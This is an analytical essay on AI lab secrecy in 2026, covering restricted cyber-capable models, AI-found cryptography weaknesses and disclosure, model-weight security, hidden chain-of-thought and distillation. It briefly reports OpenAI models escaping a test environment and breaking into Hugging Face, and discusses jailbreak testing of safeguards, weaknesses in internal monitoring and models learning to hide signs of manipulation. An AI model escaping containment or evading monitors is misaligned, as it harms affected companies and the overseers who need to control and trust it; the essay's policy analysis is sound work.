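If Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for safety, one would expect it to release a similar model once it could block the dangerous uses, and to keep an unblocked version for defenders. Anthropic did this by releasing Fable 5 with safeguards and, on the same day, launching Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners, which has the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Anthropic had also said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to all its users.

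The release date is harder to explain, because on 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it said that its own were ready. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports a manager's explanation that the company released the model because it had become more confident in the safeguards. The article also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier.

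There was evidence for that confidence. Outsiders offered rewards for defeating the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses, though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. But much of this testing took place in the weeks before the launch, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic's public assessment changed within seven days. Anthropic's fear in April was probably sincere, but commercial pressure may have influenced how soon it decided the danger was under control.

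The US government then judged the risk to be higher than Anthropic did. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to have learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic, which had withheld a model in April, now argued that the marginal risk of release was small, because the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find.

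In late June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 a few days later, though Axios could not establish what Anthropic had changed (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The episode shows that officials with no product to sell also took the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence of how large the danger was, because their order gave no details.

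### Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer over a model called Astra. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, assigns its top risk level, Critical, in cybersecurity to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for Astra and was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It was also concerned because other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026),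 that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and said it would release the model soon. At first, only a small group of testers would get the strongest cybersecurity abilities, and other defenders would get them later. OpenAI admitted to Axios that this restriction would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

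The evidence for the rating came from OpenAI. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In other tests it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. These results match the published definition of Critical fairly closely, but in September outsiders had to trust that OpenAI had described them correctly. The results also support Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. A company that withholds such a model can expect to give defenders months of extra time, but probably not years.

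The pause is good evidence that OpenAI was sincere. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Self-interest may also have contributed. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, said the effort was legitimate but that more researchers would have left the company without a pause.

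Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. While OpenAI limited Astra, Anthropic released new versions of its models with looser safeguards, after customers had complained about refusals. Some users would see about 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. A coming share sale gives a company reason both to reassure regulators and to please customers, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular warning is sincere.

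## Delay until defences are ready: vulnerability disclosure and the 2026 cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models to give defenders time. Computer security has a procedure for this kind of delay, called coordinated disclosure, which works well for ordinary software. In 2026, however, AI companies began finding weaknesses in encryption itself, which takes years to replace.

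### How coordinated disclosure works

A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to whoever can fix it, usually the software's maker. Both keep the flaw secret while the maker confirms it, writes a patch and sends it to users. The researcher sets a deadline and publishes the details when it passes, even if no patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days. If a patch arrives in time, the team waits 30 days after its release before publishing, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

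A disclosure deadline keeps a delay from becoming indefinite secrecy. Without one, the maker has little reason to hurry the repair, because a flaw that the public doesn't know about costs the maker nothing. A deadline also takes the decision to publish away from the company that the news would embarrass. Sometimes the details come out before the repair is finished, and some users are harmed. But nobody can enforce a promise to publish "when it is safe" if it sets no date and no test of what counts as safe.

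### Obscurity and Kerckhoffs's principle

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not to know how a system works. Cryptographers have distrusted it since 1883, when the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Under the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt messages. An army can change a key in minutes, much faster than it can replace a whole system after a spy has copied the manual.

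Cryptographers therefore publish their designs and invite attacks. The US government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, in 2001 after it won an open competition. People trust it because experts have tried for decades to break it and have reported how far they got.

Withholding a new attack for a while is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if people are replacing the weak system in the meantime, but otherwise it is just security through obscurity.

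### The NSA's earlier dispute with academics

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography until university researchers began publishing important work in the 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineers' association that its members might break arms-export law by publishing or presenting such work. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' papers himself, on a lawyer's advice, to spare them the legal risk. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was trying to patent, but withdrew it after protests.

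The two sides then compromised. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the agency seldom asked for changes.

In 1974, IBM researchers designing an earlier American encryption standard discovered a powerful new way to attack ciphers. They strengthened their design against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the discovery secret. Academics published the same method around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM described IBM's discovery in 1994. The secrecy left users of the standard protected, but other designers kept building ciphers with the weakness. Outsiders also suspected for years that the standard's unexplained features were a back door for the NSA, although some of them were there to protect against attacks.

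### HAWK and AES: published in full

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found by Mythos Preview, the model the company had kept from general release. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break most of the schemes now in use, and HAWK was a candidate in a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for schemes that would withstand one.

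Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The other attack was on a weakened AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and even that attack was far from practical.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of the papers to the US government and industry partners. It then published the papers in full, with working code for the HAWK attack. No system in use needed repair, so publishing the work put nobody at risk, and it also advertised the model. Anthropic followed the disclosure procedure in this case, but the case doesn't show what it would do if publication were dangerous.

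Outsiders could check the HAWK attack by running the code. The AES attack was harder to verify. The model had found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month becoming confident in it. Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people were using, and suggested that academia, government and industry would have to answer that question together.

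### The lattice results and the review group

Anthropic's next results concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. Both are part of *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break. A serious weakness in them would therefore have set back the transition already under way.

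On 16 November Anthropic showed the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group's 21 named cryptographers advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and alert the people it affects, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). Anthropic published the results on 30 November, the same day as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

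The group found no practical threat. The new attack needs a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, far more computation than older attacks that were already infeasible. Even 2^1000 operations would not be nearly enough. The result matters in theory because it shows that enlarging the standards in a certain way would add much less security than experts had believed. The group expected others to improve the attack, but still advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards and to build systems that let them swap one scheme for another.

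Two weeks was too short to repair anything but long enough for independent experts to tell the public how worried to be. CIRG also urged AI labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt took. Failed attacks are useful evidence that a system is strong, and they give an attacker little beyond a list of methods that didn't work, so a lab would struggle to justify withholding them as too dangerous.

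Even this careful process started rumours. Knodel recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that the group's website named its eminent members and promised a statement before publishing one, and that people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. Others drew conclusions from the labs' silence. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) noted on 28 November that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the fields in which labs had recently published AI-assisted proofs. He counted this as evidence, though not proof, that they were hiding something. As a reason for doubt, he noted that confirming a conjecture mathematicians already believe doesn't break a code.

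The rumours greatly exaggerated the lattice results. But the labs were in fact keeping other findings secret.

### The findings that remain secret

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery.

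There is good evidence that the weaknesses exist. British officials, as well as the NSA, confirmed an undisclosed discovery, and Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed but couldn't yet give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected these reactions. Outsiders have no paper or code with which to check how serious the weaknesses are.

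The lack of detail also misled people. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's lattice papers, which had raised doubts about the standards the agency wanted organizations to adopt. The joint statement later said the warning and the papers were unrelated. For three days, a cautious company could reasonably have concluded that it should wait before adopting the standards.

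More detail would have helped attackers too. Even without it, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, guessed from the advisory which common systems were probably weaker than experts had thought, and an attacker could do the same. The government and the companies sensibly accepted this risk, because few people would replace a system without being told that something is wrong with it.

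Withholding the timelines is harder to defend. Exact dates would let outsiders check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly. They might also help a hostile government or a commercial rival work out which generation of model can make such discoveries. The companies gave no specific reason for withholding them. The December statement also contains no hashes, although Anthropic had published hashes of unpatched software flaws in April so that it could later prove what it had known.

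### Did the labs pause?

On 3 December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the request had come weeks earlier and that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it.

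Accounts conflict on what happened next. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). One said Anthropic had been on hold since October. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) said it was unclear whether every lab had complied. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dated the order to the week of the public warning, which doesn't fit a pause that began in October.

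In their joint statement, the companies defend testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, but neither announce nor deny a pause. The labs may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing these tests. That would reconcile most of the accounts, but nobody has confirmed that they did this.

The NSA was also considering longer-lasting controls. According to Geo News, these included security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and letting the agency see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans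 could not.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes a careful case against a pause. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, and welcomes coordination with security agencies. But she opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks, and that mathematical ideas won't stay inside one country or a few labs. If defenders stop looking for weaknesses, they may learn of one only after an adversary has found it.

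Two companies separately found weaknesses, which supports the claim that others could too. The main counterargument is that the labs' work could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it and use it to make progress of its own. A pause limits what there is to steal, but better security might reduce the risk as much without stopping the research. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. But her argument doesn't depend on trusting her, and the joint statement cites it with approval.

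### Who gains from knowing first

An unrepaired weakness is valuable to an agency that reads other countries' messages. Wheatley reports that Soghoian told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case the NSA publicly urged repairs, and did so sooner than the companies had expected, which it would not have done if it only wanted to exploit the weaknesses. But it could keep reading the messages of anyone slow to upgrade.

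The labs have less to gain from a pause than from keeping their methods secret. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. But a method for getting a model to make discoveries in cryptography may also work in other branches of mathematics, and a company would want to keep it from competitors even if it posed no danger.

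Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value after the warning, according to Wheatley. Anyone who knew about the warning beforehand could also have profited directly by betting on the fall, though neither Wheatley nor Reuters reports that anyone did.

### A deadline for a worldwide repair

No single maker can patch the encryption built into browsers, bank systems and industrial equipment around the world. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and some older devices can't be updated at all. The dates below come from Otto, Anthropic and OpenAI.

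| What has to change | Target date | Time left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | Less than a month |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 | Up to seven months |
| Google's systems | 2029 | Two to three years |
| US federal systems | 2030, moved up from 2035 | Three to four years |

An ordinary 90-day deadline, counted from the joint statement, would expire in early March 2027, when most of this work would be unfinished. But waiting until 2030 assumes that nobody else will find the weaknesses for more than three years, which is unlikely if the Chinese labs really are about 90 days behind. The public warning probably does more for security than the continued secrecy, because it gets repairs started before others find the weaknesses.

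Publishing a finding could still do harm after every system had moved to new encryption. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and new encryption can't protect messages they have already copied. A company that waited until publication carried no risk might therefore never publish, even if it never decided to keep the finding secret permanently.

A workable deadline would have to come in stages. The companies could let a body such as the review group examine the findings in confidence now and report on how serious they are. They could name the affected systems once users had a realistic chance to replace them, and publish the methods on a fixed date unless they gave public reasons for a further delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have set a date for moving their own systems to the new encryption, but have not announced a date for publishing their findings.

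## Protecting model weights and training methods from theft

Keeping the cryptography findings secret doesn't protect anyone if a thief can copy them or the model that produced them. AI labs therefore also justify secrecy as a way to prevent theft.

The security argument for withholding is strongest for a model's weights, because a company can close the account of someone who misuses the model through an API, but it can't recall a stolen copy.

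In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models. The key had given them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had taken any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

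### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating how well a lab protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security. RAND calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because a thief benefits from everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing power.

The study identifies 38 ways to attack a lab. They fall into nine categories, such as running unauthorized code and taking over existing login credentials, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports that the researchers also estimated how feasible each attack would be for different kinds of attacker. The study defines five security levels by the attackers a lab should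 be able to keep out at each one.

| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | A leading state that makes the lab a top priority |

The security levels depend on the attacker, so a lab can't reach a high one just by buying good software. Even if its servers are well protected, a foreign government could bribe an engineer or tamper with equipment before delivery.

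### How secure the labs are

In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a security specialist estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. The speaker had to estimate because the labs did not state their levels publicly.

More recent evidence suggests about the same level of security. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the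 newspaper's report.

However, Anthropic had already conceded that no frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who combine previously unknown flaws. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's review of what the company published that month, says Anthropic's defences are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, while those insiders and state hackers are "out of scope". Companies want to look secure to their customers, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous accounts.

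Better protection would slow the labs down. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, reports that the labs' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs could do a lot more and that the government should require them to.

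A lab would lose sales if a rival stole its weights, so it has a commercial reason to protect them. But if criminals stole the weights and used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients would bear most of the harm. The lab's commercial interest may therefore justify less security than the public needs.

Theft also does less harm once a similar model is free to download. *Securing AI from exfiltration* points out that most of the known frontier Chinese models have open weights. Guarding a model's weights is most useful while that model is well ahead of the open ones.

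### Weights, defences and training methods

Labs can cite the danger of theft to justify keeping their model weights, the details of their defences, or their training methods secret, but it is a better reason for some of these than for others.

A lab can describe its security controls in public while hiding the gaps until it has closed them. Some details of a lab's defences could help a thief, but by Kerckhoffs's principle, a good defence should not depend on hiding how it works. For example, one of the ten controls that Anthropic lists is a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If a model had a trillion weights of one byte each and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying the weights would take more than 11 days, whether or not the thief knew about the limit. Knowing that one connection had no limit would help the thief much more.

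Anthropic also withholds details of weaknesses in the system that monitors its own models. It wants to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn how to avoid the monitoring. This is a reasonable precaution. Competitors would gain little from the details, so the main selfish reason to withhold them is to avoid embarrassment.

The case for keeping training methods secret is that guarding the weights is pointless if others can build an equally capable model from a published paper. But few criminals could afford to build one, and the companies and governments that could are also the most likely to discover the method themselves or hire someone who knows it.

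Methods are also harder to contain than weights, because departing employees remember them. Some people take documents too. American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

A training method has high commercial value because it can improve every model the lab trains afterwards. Only rich organizations can use it, which weakens the safety argument for keeping it secret but makes secrecy more profitable, because those organizations include the lab's competitors.

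The safety argument for withholding a method is stronger when the method makes training much cheaper. If it cut the cost of training a dangerous model from $300 million to $3 million, far more groups could build one, and publishing the method would be closer to publishing the weights. A lab that withholds a method to prevent theft should therefore be able to explain who could use it and what else they would need.

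### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, can reveal how a model reached its answer, and other developers can train their own models on it. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought.

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave a safety reason for hiding its model's chain of thought from users. It hoped to read the chain of thought for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. If OpenAI trained the model to keep that text polite and within its rules, the model might learn to leave out the signs without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the text untrained, but did not want to show users whatever the model wrote. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" among the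 factors it had weighed.

The safety argument is a good reason to leave the text untrained, but a weaker reason to hide it from everyone. OpenAI could have shown the untrained text to outside researchers who knew it might be offensive or wrong. Publishing the text might have created pressure to clean it up, but there would have been less pressure if only researchers saw it.

Hiding the chain of thought also makes it harder for people outside the company to check a model's safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. Customers and independent researchers who see only a summary must either do without the best evidence or trust the company to check it.

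### How distillation works

A competitor can copy some of a model's skills without stealing its weights. In a method called distillation, the competitor sends the model a large number of questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own weaker model on these examples, adjusting that model's weights until it tends to produce similar answers.

Developers often distil their own models. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial-scale AI model distillation* (2026) notes that this helps companies make smaller, cheaper versions for their customers. The dispute is about developers who distil a rival's model without permission.

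Reasoning text makes a stronger model's outputs more useful for training a weaker one. If the stronger model solves an algebra problem and returns only "42", the training example contains the correct answer but not the method. If it also returns its working, the weaker model can learn which steps to take and how to notice a mistake. Hiding the working makes copying harder, but a competitor still gets the answers.

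### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, three American developers described large campaigns to copy their models. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts on Gemini. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said the companies were targeting Claude's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks as an agent.

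The US government made the same charge in April, and on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed which American models each company had targeted and how the companies had disguised their requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

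According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the agencies said DeepSeek had used distillation to produce training data for R1, its reasoning model, so its claim to have needed very little computing power was false. They also said Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Fable 5 was unavailable for part of that time. That is long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but probably too short to build one mainly from Fable 5's answers.

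China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. CSET translated the statement, the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the charge as an extension of older American complaints about stolen intellectual property and predicts that it will lead to more export controls. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

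Some of these campaigns probably took place, since several companies and agencies describe the same pattern in detail. How much they contributed to Chinese models is less certain. A company can use its logs to count the answers a rival collected, but not to measure how much those answers improved the rival's model. The accusers also benefit from a high estimate, which makes American companies look further ahead and supports stricter rules for their competitors. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, argued in April that distilled models might not keep up as developers got better at detecting distillation.

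### What hiding the reasoning protects

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* makes the safety case against distillation. A copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so it might help people develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. Foreign governments could use it for surveillance or war, and if the copy's developer published its weights, anyone could obtain it.

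The safety argument for preventing distillation depends on how much dangerous ability the copy gains. A rival lab can build a model without safeguards whether or not it distils another lab's model, so distillation increases the danger only if it makes the rival's model more capable, or makes it capable sooner.

Anthropic has done some measurement of distillation attacks. It counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them improves on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic has summarized its models' thinking by default since Claude Opus 4. The text that Fable 5 writes between actions can also reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic had a smaller model shorten much of it.

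Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts. According to the practitioner's review, the defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

So hiding the reasoning protects both safety and market position, because a rival that learns less about hacking and coding is less dangerous and has a worse product to sell. The reduction in hacking ability supports Anthropic's safety claim, but the company would have good commercial reasons to hide the text even without that benefit.

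A lab could also compromise by letting researchers read a few hundred original chains of thought. That would let them study how the model reasons, but it is well below the threshold of 10,000 transcripts and too few to copy the model. Anthropic could not safely offer the same quota to every anonymous customer, because someone with 24,000 fake accounts could pool the transcripts. But it could offer the quota to researchers whose identity it had checked, and the risk of distillation alone would not justify refusing them.

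Hiding a model's reasoning may also lead attackers to steal its weights instead. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities. The public gains less from hidden reasoning if a state can steal the whole model.

### Checking security without helping thieves

Secrecy about security can hide weak defences, and customers and lawmakers can't press a lab to fix problems they don't know about. Secrecy also makes criticism easy to dismiss. Anthropic could dispute RAND's assessment because the assessors had not seen its internal systems, but outsiders can see those systems only if Anthropic lets them.

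Publishing every weakness would be reckless, but a lab can say how strong its defences are without explaining how to defeat them. Anthropic partly did this in its August report by listing the ten controls and admitting that they would not stop the most capable states. The admission was useful to customers, and those states had probably assumed it already. But Anthropic also redacted caveats to six of the controls without saying which six, so readers can't tell which descriptions are complete.

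Outside reviewers can examine material that is withheld from the public. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on private evidence. That review wasn't about the security of weights, but a METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic fixed. The public learned that the monitoring had been weaker than it should have been without learning how to evade it.

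Reviewers can also check the reasons for secrecy. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it removed text that would make misuse more likely, or that was commercially sensitive and would not benefit the public enough. It asks everyone who reviews the full version to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. A reviewer could therefore object if Anthropic had removed the description of a gap in its defences that was embarrassing but that a thief could not use.

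An assessor with full internal access could publish the RAND security level a lab had reached in protecting its model weights, and whether it was on course for the next level, without describing any gaps in its defenses.

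## Withholding research so as not to speed up AI development

A training method can do harm when other AI labs use it, even if no thief or criminal does. If a lab publishes a way to make models much more capable, its rivals will improve their models sooner, and researchers will have less time to make those models safe. By this argument, a careful lab should keep its capability research to itself.

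Rivals that could use a lab's published research to speed up their own AI development also compete with the lab for customers, so withholding the research serves its commercial interests too. The safety case for withholding depends on whether faster progress is dangerous, whether publication speeds it up much, and whether the lab would use the time it gained.

### Less time for safety research

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, each generation of models has less time to help with safety research before a more capable one replaces it, and that competition draws people and computing power away from safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise called for slower progress in capabilities so that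 work on preventing risks could keep up.

Delaying AI development can also do harm. Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so even a short delay could matter to people now alive if advanced AI would greatly extend their lives. He also suggests that developers may be unable to invent or install some safety measures until the rest of the system is highly developed. If so, an extra month for safety work is more useful just before a lab finishes a dangerous system than years earlier.

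### How much publication helps rivals

Bostrom expected more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development. Much research was already public when he wrote, and a general rule against secrecy might even slow progress, because companies would earn less from their discoveries. A single lab that chose to publish more would probably speed up the field a little, especially if it published theory or general methods.

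Some papers, most obviously Google's transformer paper, have a much larger effect. Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the startup Imbue, told Albergotti in 2024 that most of the largest and most successful AI companies were building on work from Google or universities.

Bostrom worried more about how close the AI race would be than about its speed. If every lab has the same algorithms, the leader has little time to spare. He imagined a safety measure that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works. A lab with a year's lead could wait for it and stay ahead, but a lab with a month's lead that waited would lose first place to a less careful competitor.

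The case for withholding research to avoid speeding up AI development grows stronger as AI becomes more dangerous. Bostrom pointed out that research published long before the final stage would have spread by then even if it had been withheld, so a lab could publish at first and stop later. Amodei believes the dangerous period has arrived. But if Chinese labs are only about 90 days behind, withholding research now protects a lead of a few months at most.

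### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions developers take. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

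A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

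*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and takes only the precautions its lead allows. With a lead of *Δ* over the second team, its safety level is *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1.

The table applies the model's formulas to a race between two teams.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster when skill matters a lot and enmity is high (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | Risk of disaster when skill matters little and enmity is moderate (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) |
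|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

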